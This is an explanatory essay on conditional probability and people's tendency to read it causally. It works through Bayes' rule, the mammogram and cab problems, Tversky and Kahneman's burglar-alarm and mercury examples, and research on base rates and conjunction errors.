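# Expert judgements of conditional probability and the tendency to read them causally

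## What is a conditional probability, and what does it mean to read one causally?

A conditional probability is the probability of one event among the cases in which another event occurs. Examples include the chance of rain on days that begin overcast and the chance that a borrower who has already missed a payment will default. Statisticians write "the probability of B given A" as P(B|A). Doctors, engineers and risk analysts rely on conditional probabilities, and where records are poor they ask an expert for them. Obtaining probabilities from a person through structured questioning is called elicitation.

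Someone asked how probable B is given A may misunderstand "given A" and answer how strongly A would bring B about. These two quantities can differ greatly. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1977) reported a related effect in *Causal Thinking in Judgment under Uncertainty*. When people judge a conditional probability, evidence that they see as a cause of the event sways them more than equally informative evidence that they see as its effect.

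### Counting cases

Take a street of 200 houses. Fifty have a cellar, and 10 of those 50 flooded last winter. The probability of flooding given a cellar is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The 150 houses without cellars play no part in the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard definition, which is the same count expressed as a ratio:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

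The ratio is undefined if A never happens. It does not refer to time or causes, so the calculation is the same whether A produces B, B produces A, or neither influences the other.

Swapping A and B changes the answer, because it changes which cases go into the denominator. If 12 houses on the street flooded in all, the probability of a cellar given flooding is 10 out of 12, or 83%. The 10 houses with both features appear in both fractions, and this shared term connects the two probabilities. P(A and B) equals P(B|A) × P(A), and it also equals P(A|B) × P(B). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' rule:

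P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

The rule converts a conditional probability in one direction into the probability in the other, but it requires P(A) and P(B). P(A) is the base rate of A, which is how common A is in the relevant population before anyone considers the evidence about a particular case.

### The mammogram problem

David Eddy, a physician and health-policy researcher, gave American doctors a problem of this kind and published the result in 1982. In the problem, 1% of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for about 10% of those who do not. Eddy asked the doctors how probable it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer.

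Counting 1,000 women settles it.

| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All women | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer, which is 7.5%. Many versions of the problem use a false-positive rate of 9.6%, which raises the answer to just under 8%. The test is fairly good, but healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

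About 95 out of 100 physicians answered around 75%, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Eddy's sample was informal, so the exact share deserves little weight, but careless arithmetic is unlikely to explain an answer ten times too high. Their answer is close to 80%, the probability of a positive mammogram given cancer, so they seem to have given P(positive|cancer) when the question was about P(cancer|positive). Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy or the confusion of the inverse, shortened here to inverse confusion.

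The two probabilities in Eddy's problem also differ in how they relate to cause and effect. A tumour causes a positive mammogram, so judging how probable a positive result is if there is a tumour means reasoning from cause to effect. This is a predictive judgement. Judging how probable a tumour is if the result is positive means reasoning from effect to cause, which is a diagnostic judgement. Both terms describe the direction of reasoning, so a predictive judgement need not be about the future and a diagnostic one need not be about medicine. A historian who asks how likely a bad harvest was to set off a riot in 1789 is making a predictive judgement, and a plumber who infers a frost from a burst pipe is making a diagnostic one.

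### The barometer

Many pairs of events are linked even though neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the best-known example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1969). When atmospheric pressure drops, the reading on a barometer falls, and a storm arrives soon afterwards. The falling reading is a good sign of a storm, but the barometer has no effect on the weather. The two events are linked because the drop in pressure influences both, which makes it their common cause.

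Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose the pressure drops on 200 days out of 1,000. The barometer's needle falls on 180 of those days and on 20 of the other 800. Storms follow on 75% of the days when the pressure drops and on 5% of the rest, which makes 190 storms in all. Suppose too that the needle carries no information about storms beyond what it indicates about the pressure. A storm then follows on 136 of the 200 days when the needle falls (135 with a pressure drop and 1 without), so the probability of a storm given a falling needle is 68%.

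If someone pushes the needle down with a finger every morning, storms still occur on 190 days in 1,000, so the probability of a storm on a day when the needle is down is 19%.

Both figures answer a sensible question. The 68% answers the evidential reading of "the probability of a storm given that the needle falls", which is how probable a storm is once one learns that the needle has fallen, however the two are linked. On the causal reading, the same phrase refers to how far the needle's fall would produce or prevent a storm, and the needle makes no difference. Only the evidential reading matches the definition of P(B|A).

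The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for the other quantity, the intervention probability. P(B|do(A)) is the probability of B if someone brought A about from outside. Observing an event gives information about its causes, and through them about their other effects. An intervention doesn't provide this information, because the event then has a different cause, in this case the hand that moves the needle. To calculate P(storm|do(needle down)), we keep the probabilities for pressure and for storms as they were and drop the needle's dependence on the pressure. This gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19.

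The two quantities sometimes coincide. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, uses the example of a light and its switch. Seeing the switch up and putting it up oneself normally lead to the same expectation about the light. The quantities differ when one reasons from the light to the switch, because a dark bulb is evidence that the switch is down, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the switch. The same text sketches a model in which a general proneness to drugs leads people to both marijuana and hard drugs, while the side-effects of marijuana reduce the appetite for anything stronger. In this model, learning that someone takes marijuana raises the probability that they take hard drugs, but giving someone marijuana lowers it. The model may well be wrong about drugs, but it shows that an expert who knows the effect of A on B perfectly could still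 give a conditional probability on the wrong side of the base rate by reading it causally.

People can tell the two quantities apart. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, ran four experiments in which participants learned about a causal system only by observation and then made predictions. The predictions depended on whether participants believed that someone had observed an event or produced it. A causal reading of "given A" may therefore arise because the wording of an ordinary probability question does not mark the distinction, and need not mean that people cannot grasp it.

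### Evidence runs both ways

Causes and effects are not interchangeable, but evidence obeys a rule of symmetry. If learning A makes B more probable, then learning B makes A more probable. Stated exactly, for events that are neither impossible nor certain:

P(B|A) > P(B|not A) if and only if P(A|B) > P(A|not B)

The proof needs only the definition of conditional probability. Write a for P(A), b for P(B) and j for P(A and B). Then P(B|A) is j/a. The cases with B but without A have probability b − j, and all the cases without A have probability 1 − a, so P(B|not A) is (b − j)/(1 − a). The left-hand inequality is therefore

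j/a > (b − j)/(1 − a)

Both denominators are positive, and multiplying through by them gives j − aj > ab − aj. Adding aj to each side leaves

j > ab, that is, P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

This condition stays the same when A and B are swapped, so the same argument shows that it is also equivalent to P(A|B) > P(A|not B), which completes the proof. Replacing "greater than" with "less than" throughout gives the rule for evidence against, and replacing it with "equal to" gives the rule for irrelevance.

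The barometer figures fit the rule. A storm follows on 68% of days when the needle falls and 7% of days when it does not. The needle falls before 72% of storms and on 8% of days without one.

The rule guarantees that the two differences have the same direction, but their sizes can be very unequal. In the mammogram table, having cancer raises the probability of a positive result by 70 percentage points, from 10% to 80%. A positive rather than a negative result raises the probability of cancer by about 7 points, from 0.2% to 7.5%. The ratios to the base rates, however, are equal. A positive result is about 7.5 times as probable given cancer as it is overall (10.7%), and cancer is about 7.5 times as probable given a positive result as it is overall (1%). Both ratios equal P(A and B) divided by P(A) × P(B).

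If learning A makes B more likely, then learning B makes A more likely, but this rule doesn't hold for interventions. Putting the switch up makes the light more likely to be on, but tampering with the bulb won't move the switch. This difference can be used to test how experts read conditional probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. An expert who says that A makes B more likely but that B has no bearing on A is incoherent if both statements are about conditional probability, but both may be true if they are about what would happen under intervention.

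### Why experts have to supply the numbers

A Bayesian network (or belief network) is a widely used kind of model built from conditional probabilities. It consists of a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The variables with arrows pointing into X are called the parents of X, and the table for X lists the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values. In a network for the barometer, arrows run from pressure to the needle and from pressure to storms. Five numbers fill its tables: how often the pressure drops, how often the needle falls with and without a drop, and how often storms come with and without one. Multiplying the appropriate entries gives the probability of every combination of the three events, and the 68% follows from those by counting. Modellers usually draw the arrows from cause to effect, though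 the laws of probability do not require it.

Real networks are much bigger. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) takes examples from a network built to help choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. One entry is the probability that a patient can swallow only liquid food, given that the tumour encircles the oesophagus, has a polyp-like shape and is more than 10 cm long. The table needs a separate entry for every other combination of those features. Three yes-or-no parents make 8 combinations and ten make 1,024, and a whole network can need thousands of numbers. Patient databases are often incomplete, biased or too small to fill such tables reliably, and published studies hardly ever report the particular conditional probabilities the network needs. The remaining source is a specialist, who may have no training in probability. Renooij warns that people new to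 the notation easily confuse the two sides of the vertical bar.

### Three different errors

People can misjudge P(B|A) in several ways, which call for different remedies. In inverse confusion, they give P(A|B) instead. In base-rate neglect, they use the evidence but give too little weight to how common the outcome is to begin with. In a causal reading, they judge what effect A would have on B rather than what A indicates about B.

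Ignoring the base rate and inverting the probability give different answers to Eddy's problem. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, calculates that a doctor who ignored the base rate, and so treated cancer and no cancer as equally common, would answer 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. A doctor who inverted the probability would answer 80%. The physicians mostly said 70% to 80%, which fits inversion better, but a nine-point gap in one informal survey is weak evidence. A strictly causal reading would give 1%, because marking a woman's test as positive does not give her cancer, so P(cancer|do(positive)) stays at the base rate. The best-known mistake about conditional probability is therefore not a causal reading in this strict sense, though thinking from disease to symptom may be part of why people invert.

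A wrong numerical answer does not always show which error produced it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. One question described a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the probability of disease after a positive result was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. Respondents could reach 95% by ignoring the base rate, or by inverting the false-positive rate and taking "5% of healthy people test positive" to mean that 5% of people who test positive are healthy.

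People in the same survey also made errors because they started from the wrong base rate. For a 45-year-old woman with no special risk factors, and with no statistics supplied, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The figures based on published research are 0.2% to 0.3% before and 3% to 9% after. Someone who started from 5% and applied Bayes' rule with the published accuracy of mammography would reach between 41% and 63%, so much of the error in the second estimate came from the first. Morgan and colleagues likewise attribute most of the overestimation across their scenarios to the starting estimates.

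An experimenter can isolate any influence of causal beliefs by holding all the statistics fixed and changing only the account of what causes what. Inverse confusion and base-rate neglect depend on the numbers, so neither would by itself change the answers. In three experiments of this type by Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), participants judged an event more probable when a causal chain connected it to the evidence than when the two shared a common cause. They also gave higher probabilities when the evidence was a cause of the event than when it was an effect.

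## What did Tversky and Kahneman find?

In *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) argue that the weight people give to a piece of evidence depends on the causal role they see in it, even when its informativeness stays the same. The chapter, which returns to the argument of their 1977 paper, was first published in 1980 and reprinted in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a collection they edited with Paul Slovic.

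Heavy rain is causal evidence that a particular cellar flooded last night, because rain can flood a cellar. A ruined carpet is diagnostic evidence, because a flood would have ruined it. A flooded cellar next door is what Tversky and Kahneman call indicational evidence, because it neither causes the flood nor results from it, but the same rain would explain both. The falling barometer needle is another example. If an insurer had picked the house at random from a file in which 80% of the cellars had flooded, that percentage would also be evidence, but it would be incidental, because it has no causal connection with the flood.

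Under the laws of probability, the weight of any of these kinds of evidence depends only on how much more probable the evidence is if the cellar flooded than if it stayed dry. Tversky and Kahneman predicted that people would instead give causal evidence more weight than equally strong diagnostic evidence, and would largely ignore incidental evidence once they had a causal account to rely on. The best-known test of the second prediction is the cab problem, about a witness to a hit-and-run accident, which became a standard problem in research on base rates.

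A fair comparison of causal and diagnostic evidence requires two facts that are equally informative about each other. Most pairs are unequal on at least one measure. In Eddy's mammogram problem, cancer raises the probability of a positive result far more than a positive result raises the probability of cancer, so someone could reasonably say that cancer is more informative about the result than the result is about cancer. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this difficulty by choosing pairs of features that are equally common.

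### Eye colour and height

One problem asked which is more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother has blue eyes, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter has blue eyes. People could also answer that the two are equally probable, which is correct. Queen Mary University of London's *Causal and diagnostic reasoning*, a set of teaching pages, gives the results for 165 people:

| Answer | People | Share |
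|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 75 | 45% |
| Daughter's blue eyes, given the mother's | 69 | 42% |
| Mother's blue eyes, given the daughter's | 21 | 13% |

The equality follows from counting. If 1,000 mothers have one daughter each, and blue eyes are equally common in both generations, there might be 300 blue-eyed mothers and 300 blue-eyed daughters. If both have blue eyes in 180 pairs, the probability that the daughter has blue eyes given that the mother does is 180 out of 300, and so is the probability that the mother has blue eyes given that the daughter does. Both fractions count the same 180 pairs, so they could differ only if the number of blue-eyed mothers differed from the number of blue-eyed daughters.

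The most common answer was the correct one, that the two probabilities are equal. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on causal beliefs, describes an "overwhelming majority" as favouring the inference from mother to daughter, but only 42% did. The bias appears among the 90 people who thought the probabilities differed, of whom 69 favoured the causal direction and 21 the reverse. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials. So the experiment gives good evidence that people who answer wrongly tend to favour the causal direction, but no evidence that most people favour it.

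An unequal answer would be justified if a person believed that eye colours were changing from one generation to the next. Suppose only 270 of the 1,000 daughters had blue eyes, and there were still 180 pairs in which both mother and daughter did. The probability that a daughter has blue eyes given that her mother does would remain 60%, but the probability that a mother has blue eyes given that her daughter does would rise to 67%. Someone who thought that blue eyes were becoming rarer should therefore have picked the option that only 21 people chose. The popular answer would be justified only if blue eyes were becoming more common, and it seems unlikely that 69 people had this in mind.

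Similarity is a harder rival explanation to exclude. Queen Mary University of London's account mentions that people generally see a daughter as more similar to her mother than a mother to her daughter. People also customarily say that children take after their parents, not the reverse. If people judge these probabilities by resemblance, this custom alone could lead them to judge the two probabilities unequal, without any thought of inheritance as a cause. Mothers and daughters differ in both age and causal role, so the eye-colour problem cannot separate these explanations.

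In a related problem, people judged whether one can predict a son's height from his father's more accurately than a father's height from his son's. They tended to favour the prediction of the son. Here too the two directions are equal, provided that heights vary as much among fathers as among sons. The correlation between the two heights, r, is a single number with no direction. The best straight-line prediction leaves a typical error of

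s × √(1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the heights that one is trying to predict. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 7 cm in both generations, the typical error is 6.1 cm in either direction. It makes no difference if sons are taller than fathers on average, because the prediction allows for the averages.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* also suggests a reason for the asymmetry. When people reason from the daughter's eyes to the mother's, they may remember that the father could be responsible, but they may forget him when they reason from mother to daughter, where he matters just as much. If this is right, the asymmetry comes from neglecting alternative causes in one direction of reasoning, not simply from overrating causes.

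### The burglar alarm

The eye-colour problem concerns how strongly one fact supports another. Tversky and Kahneman also devised problems in which the same fact can seem to raise or lower the probability of another, depending on whether one treats it as a cause or as a sign. These are the clearest cases of a causal reading in their work, because the reading changes which of two probabilities seems larger.

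*Stat 110 Ch 2, Ex 14* (2020), a worked solution to a probability textbook exercise, reproduces the set-up of the best-known example. Before the end of next year, Peter might install a burglar alarm in his home (event A), and burglars might break into it (event B). People compare the probability that Peter installs an alarm given a burglary with the probability that he installs one given no burglary. They also compare the probability of a burglary given that he installs an alarm with its probability given that he doesn't.

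The usual answers are that Peter is more likely to install an alarm if there is a burglary, and that a burglary is less likely if Peter installs an alarm. In symbols,

P(A|B) > P(A|not B) and P(B|A) < P(B|not A)

No probability distribution fits both answers, because the symmetry rule for evidence requires the two inequalities to point the same way. Each answer makes sense by itself, since a burglary frightens people into buying alarms and alarms deter burglars.

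Suppose that, of 1,000 homes like Peter's, 100 have acquired an alarm by the end of the year and 50 have been burgled. If alarms and burglaries were unrelated, 5 homes would have had both. The usual answers contradict each other because the one about alarms requires more than 5 such homes and the one about burglaries requires fewer than 5.

Which of the two answers has to go? The problem does not settle that, because it depends on how many people buy an alarm after a burglary. Some invented figures show how. Let 1,000 homes start the year without an alarm, and let 100 owners, no different from the rest, install one in January. During the year burglars break into 2% of the homes with an alarm and 6% of the homes without one, which makes 2 and 54 burglaries. Some of the 54 victims without an alarm then buy one. At the end of the year, the counts look like this:

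| | 18 of the 54 victims buy an alarm | 1 of the 54 victims buys an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with an alarm | 118 | 101 |
| Burglary given an alarm | 20 of 118 (17%) | 3 of 101 (3%) |
| Burglary given no alarm | 36 of 882 (4%) | 53 of 899 (6%) |
| Alarm given a burglary | 20 of 56 (36%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| Alarm given no burglary | 98 of 944 (10%) | 98 of 944 (10%) |

An alarm cuts the risk of a burglary by two-thirds in both columns. But where many victims buy alarms, a home with an alarm is about four times as likely as a home without one to have had a burglary that year. The alarm protects the house and is also a sign that someone has already broken in. With these figures, an alarm is on balance a sign of burglary if as few as 4 of the 54 victims buy one. A person who answers "less likely" because alarms deter burglars has estimated something close to the intervention probability, the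 chance of a burglary if someone fitted an alarm in January. That probability is 2% in both columns and can be far from P(B|A).

Tversky and Kahneman's interpretation rests on the particular way people contradict themselves. In both comparisons, people treat whatever follows the word "given" as the cause. Incoherence alone would not show that they read the questions causally, because a person who thought only about signs would also be incoherent, in the opposite way. That person would judge an alarm less likely given a burglary, because a burglary suggests the house had no alarm, and a burglary more likely given an alarm, because an alarm suggests a past burglary.

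The phrase "before the end of next year" does not fix the order of events, so a respondent may imagine a burglary followed by the purchase of an alarm when answering one question, and an alarm followed by a burglary when answering the other. Both answers could then be true, because they concern different pairs of events. The definitions of A and B do not permit this reading, since each event keeps the same meaning throughout, but everyday speech easily does. The problem therefore shows how people interpret an undated question, but not that the same people would misjudge a conditional probability if the question stated that the alarm was already installed on 1 January.

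### The mercury law

Tversky and Kahneman's mercury problem has the same structure as the alarm problem. It concerns whether Congress will pass a law against mercury pollution within a few years, and whether mercury will kill many people in that period. People judge the law more probable if there are many deaths than if there are few, since deaths put pressure on politicians. They judge a high death toll less probable if the law passes than if it does not, since the law should reduce pollution. No probability distribution is consistent with both judgements, by the same argument as for the alarm.

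The usual answers consider only the causal effect of each fact and leave out what it may indicate about the other. A high death toll may indicate that no law was in force, and the passing of a law may indicate that many people had been dying. The causal and evidential considerations support opposite conclusions, so a coherent answer has to weigh them against each other and apply the result to both questions.

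The mercury problem is closer than the others to the work of a professional forecaster. One could in principle count burglaries in a thousand homes, but the mercury problem concerns one Congress and one period of years, so no record of frequencies can show which answer is wrong. The answers can only be checked for consistency with each other. Tversky and Kahneman's 1977 paper cites a 1972 article by Murray Turoff on cross-impact analysis, a forecasting method in which experts judge how each possible event changes the probability of the others. Experts who answer such questions the way most people answer the mercury problem will give numbers that contradict each other.

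In both the alarm and the mercury problems, a harm prompts a remedy that then reduces the harm. This arrangement is common in public policy, medicine and engineering, but it is a special case. When a cause and its effect simply go together, as with rain and floods, the causal and evidential readings give the same direction of change, so people could read every such question causally without this kind of comparison revealing a contradiction. The two problems show what people do when the readings conflict, but not how often that happens in an expert's ordinary work.

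### Easy explanations and slow revision

Tversky and Kahneman used the same asymmetry to account for why people easily explain surprising outcomes but seldom change the beliefs that made those outcomes surprising. Explaining an outcome means reasoning forward from cause to effect, starting with existing beliefs about how things work, while revising those beliefs means reasoning backward from the outcome. If people find forward reasoning easier and more convincing, they will fit a surprising fact into their existing beliefs before considering whether it counts against them.

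Tversky and Kahneman gave respondents a character sketch of a student, Tom W., that described him as orderly, rather mechanical and lacking sympathy for other people. They then told respondents that Tom W. was training to teach disabled children, and asked them to explain how his personality had led to this choice. Most respondents found a way to reconcile the choice with the sketch, and few concluded that the sketch might be wrong.

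Bayes' rule shows how much doubt the career choice should have raised. Suppose that a reader begins 80% sure that the sketch is accurate, and thinks that a person like that has a 1% chance of choosing such a career, compared with 5% for a student about whom the sketch is wrong. After learning of the choice, the reader should be

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 44%

sure that the sketch is accurate. These figures are made up, but any reader who finds the choice surprising given the sketch, and less surprising without it, ought to trust the sketch less afterwards. As evidence of a bias the demonstration is weaker than the alarm problem, because the instructions asked for an explanation. A respondent who privately doubted the sketch might still have supplied the story that the experimenters requested.

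Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at the research group Decision Research in Oregon, had examined in 1977 what people take a good explanation to be. Fischhoff, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, presented an event with two possible causes. In one item, a person steals office supplies from work, and the two candidates are that the person was poor and that the person was unreliable. Some groups of participants chose the better explanation. Other groups considered the same event and causes but answered a different question, which Fischhoff thought might be what people really mean by "a better explanation". Two of these questions matter most here:

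- Who is more likely to steal, a poor person or an unreliable one? This compares P(event|cause) for the two causes.
- Is the thief more likely to have been poor or to have been unreliable? This compares P(cause|event).

Participants also judged which cause made the more coherent story, which fitted the act better, and which made it easier to imagine how the theft came about. Fischhoff then checked which of these three judgements most closely matched the choices of the better explanation.

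The closest match was P(cause|event). This conflicts with the philosopher Carl Hempel's covering-law model, which Fischhoff describes as the most widely accepted account of explanation. On Hempel's view, one explains an event by showing that it was to be expected, so the better of two causes is the one that makes the event more probable.

The two criteria can favour different causes. In an imaginary firm of 1,000 employees, 30 steal, including 5 of the 50 who are poor and 12 of the 200 who are unreliable. A poor employee is more likely to steal than an unreliable one (10% against 6%), but a thief is more likely to be unreliable than poor (40% against 17%). Fischhoff's participants would tend to call unreliability the better explanation, but a manager who took it as the better warning sign would be wrong. Fischhoff saw a danger that people who judge explanations this way would explain the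 past to their own satisfaction but learn little that helps them to predict.

Fischhoff's result also limits how far Tversky and Kahneman's thesis extends. When asked about explanation, people made choices that resembled a diagnostic judgement. If they turned every question about two linked events into a question about the strength of a cause, they should instead have preferred the cause that made the event more probable. The two findings are compatible because Tversky and Kahneman compared how much weight people give evidence in each direction, while Fischhoff asked which judgement people associate with the word "explanation". Together, the findings suggest that a question's wording affects which of the two conditional probabilities comes to mind.

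In Fischhoff's study, the distinction between P(event|cause) and P(cause|event) made little difference to people's choices for most of the everyday events he first wrote down, and he had to search for cases where it did. He recruited 282 paid participants through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. Across the 39 items in the first round, the different questions mostly led to the same choices, with a median correlation of about 0.8. He kept only the items on which the questions produced different answers, which left 30, and even among those the median correlation was 0.58.

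### Causes that make a longer story seem more probable

In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested causal thinking against a simpler law, the conjunction rule. The rule is that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. For example, every day with both rain and wind is a day with rain, so days with both cannot outnumber days with rain. People who judge a combination more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

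Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or a motive to an event can make it seem more probable. In one experiment, people read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Some were given the statement that he had killed an employee, while others were given a version adding that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The version with the motive ranked higher on average, although it describes only some of the cases that the plain statement covers.

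Such errors also occur when no causes are involved. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every such "ing" word also has "n" in the sixth place, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for the larger class. Words ending in "ing" are easier to call to mind. A conjunction error about a motive could arise in a similar way, because the motive makes the crime easier to imagine.

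A problem about heart attacks comes closer to isolating the effect of the link between events. People judged whether a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Many chose the combination. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the combination so that one man had had a heart attack and a different, unrelated man was over 55. Each fact was as probable as before, but far fewer people made the error of choosing the combination. The connection between age and heart attacks must therefore have contributed to the original answers. This comparison cannot show whether people saw age as a cause of heart attacks or only knew that the two go together.

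Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At an international congress on forecasting in 1982, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was higher. A second pair of questions, about a fall in American oil consumption either alone or together with a sharp rise in oil prices, produced the same pattern. In both cases the added event was a possible cause of the original one.

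Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The group that considered the suspension alone had to think of possible reasons for it, and may not have thought of Poland. The results show that experts' estimates depend on whether the question mentions a cause, but an expert who saw both versions side by side might not have rated the combination higher.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed these errors to what they called natural assessments. People judge similarity, causation and the ease of recalling examples whether or not anyone asks them to. Such an assessment can distort a probability judgement in two ways. A person may confuse it with the judgement that the question calls for, or may understand the question but still be influenced by the assessment, which acts as an anchor and pulls the answer towards it. Tversky and Kahneman compared this anchoring to an effect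 in vision. When two objects take up equal space in a picture, the one that seems further away also looks larger on the page, even to a viewer who knows the difference between an object's size and the size of its image. Clearer wording should therefore help an expert who has misunderstood "given A", but it may do little for one who understands the phrase and whose estimate is still influenced by a causal impression.

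Misreading the question could by itself explain some causal conjunction errors. An analyst might take "an invasion and a suspension" to mean "a suspension, if there is an invasion". Suppose the probability of an invasion is 1%, and the probability of a suspension is 20% after an invasion and 0.3% otherwise. The probability of a suspension is then about 0.5%, and the probability of both events is 0.2%. An analyst who misread the question would answer 20%, which is far above both figures but is the correct conditional probability.

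The psychologists Ahn and Nosek argue that nobody has convincingly ruled out a related misreading in experiments where people judge whether one reason or two explain an action. People asked how probable the reasons are given the action may reverse the conditional probability and report how probable the action is given the reasons. A second reason can make the action more probable, so a higher rating for two reasons would then not be a fallacy. Earlier researchers had taken low ratings for some pairs of reasons as a sign that people were not reversing the probability, but Ahn and Nosek reply that a pair may get a low rating because the two reasons do not form a coherent story.

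The forecasters seem less likely to have misread the question completely. Their average estimates were below 1% in both versions, which would be very low for the chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion of Poland. Such low estimates fit better with anchoring, in which the forecasters understood that they were judging an improbable combination, but the causal link between its parts raised their estimates somewhat.

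## Why do some background statistics count and others not?

People often give a base rate too little weight. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues questioned 20 senior physicians, 20 junior doctors and 20 final-year students at Harvard Medical School. Their question, nearly the same as the one Morgan and colleagues later used, was about a rare disease and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Almost half of the 60 said that someone with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. Only 11 gave the correct answer of 2%.

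In other problems, people make considerable use of base rates. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, explain the difference by distinguishing causal from incidental base rates. A causal base rate suggests a cause that makes each case more or less likely to turn out a certain way. If most of a class failed an exam, for example, the exam was probably hard, which lowers every student's chances. An incidental base rate suggests no such cause. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people combine causal base rates with what they know about the individual case, but usually drop incidental ones once they have more specific evidence.

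### Exams and courses

The psychologist Icek Ajzen tested the distinction in 1977. Participants read a short description of a student's academic ability and judged how likely the student was to have passed a particular exam at Yale. Some learned that about 75% of the class had passed, and others that about 75% had failed. Another set of participants learned about a sample of students interviewed by an educational psychologist who was studying reactions to success or failure. The psychologist had deliberately chosen the sample so that about 75% had passed, or about 75% had failed, so these percentages did not indicate how hard the exam was.

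The average judgement was 34 percentage points higher with a high pass rate than with a low one when the rate described the class, and 12 points higher when it described the psychologist's sample.

By Bayes' rule, raising the base rate from 25% to 75% should raise the judgement by 50 points if the description is uninformative, and by less if it is informative. A rise of 34 points would be about right if the description were four times as probable for a student who passed as for one who failed, but a rise of 12 points would require it to be about 19 times as probable. A few words about academic ability are unlikely to be that informative, so participants probably gave the incidental base rate too little weight.

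This conclusion assumes that the student came from the psychologist's sample. A participant who thought the description was of another student on the course would be right to ignore how the psychologist chose people to interview.

In Ajzen's second study, participants read a personality sketch of a student and judged whether the student would choose a course in history or economics. When they learned that 70% of students had enrolled in one course and 30% in the other, they gave the popular course an average probability of 65% and the unpopular one 36%. When the same proportions came from a professor's decision to interview 70 students from one course and 30 from the other, the difference was only 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

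The same kind of statistic can seem causal in one setting and incidental in another. Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told people that few participants in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger in distress, then showed them a filmed interview with one of those participants. The low rate of helping had no effect on their predictions of whether that participant had helped. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people attributed the low rate to an unusually unhelpful group of participants, when they should have concluded that the situation discouraged helping. When many students fail an exam, it is more natural to blame the exam than the class. In line with this explanation, the base rate did affect predictions in several later studies when experimenters stressed that the sample was representative.

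### The cab problem

The cab problem, about a hit-and-run accident at night, has two versions, one with an incidental base rate and one with a causal base rate. In the first version, 85% of the cabs in a city are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab in the accident was Blue. When a court tests the witness under the conditions of that night, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

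Suppose that cabs of both colours are equally likely to have accidents. Of 1,000 such accidents, 150 would then involve Blue cabs and 850 Green ones. The witness would correctly report a Blue cab in 120 of the 150, and would mistakenly report one in 170 of the 850. The cab would therefore be Blue in 120 of the 290 cases in which the witness said so, which is 41%. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(Blue|"Blue") = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.41

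The median and most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the number of Blue cabs.

People do understand that the number of cabs matters. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. They asked another group how likely the witness was to say that the cab was Blue, without revealing what the witness had said. This group relied on the base rate and ignored the witness's errors, giving a median answer of 15%. The correct answer is 29%, because a witness who makes mistakes will call many Green cabs Blue.

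In the second version, the two companies are roughly equal in size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%, so a Green cab is 5.7 times as likely to have an accident as a Blue one. The median answer fell to 60%, though individual answers varied widely. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people infer that Green drivers are more reckless or less competent, which makes any particular Green cab more likely to have caused the accident. If instead 85% of the city's cabs are Green, that gives no reason to think that one Green cab is more dangerous than one Blue cab.

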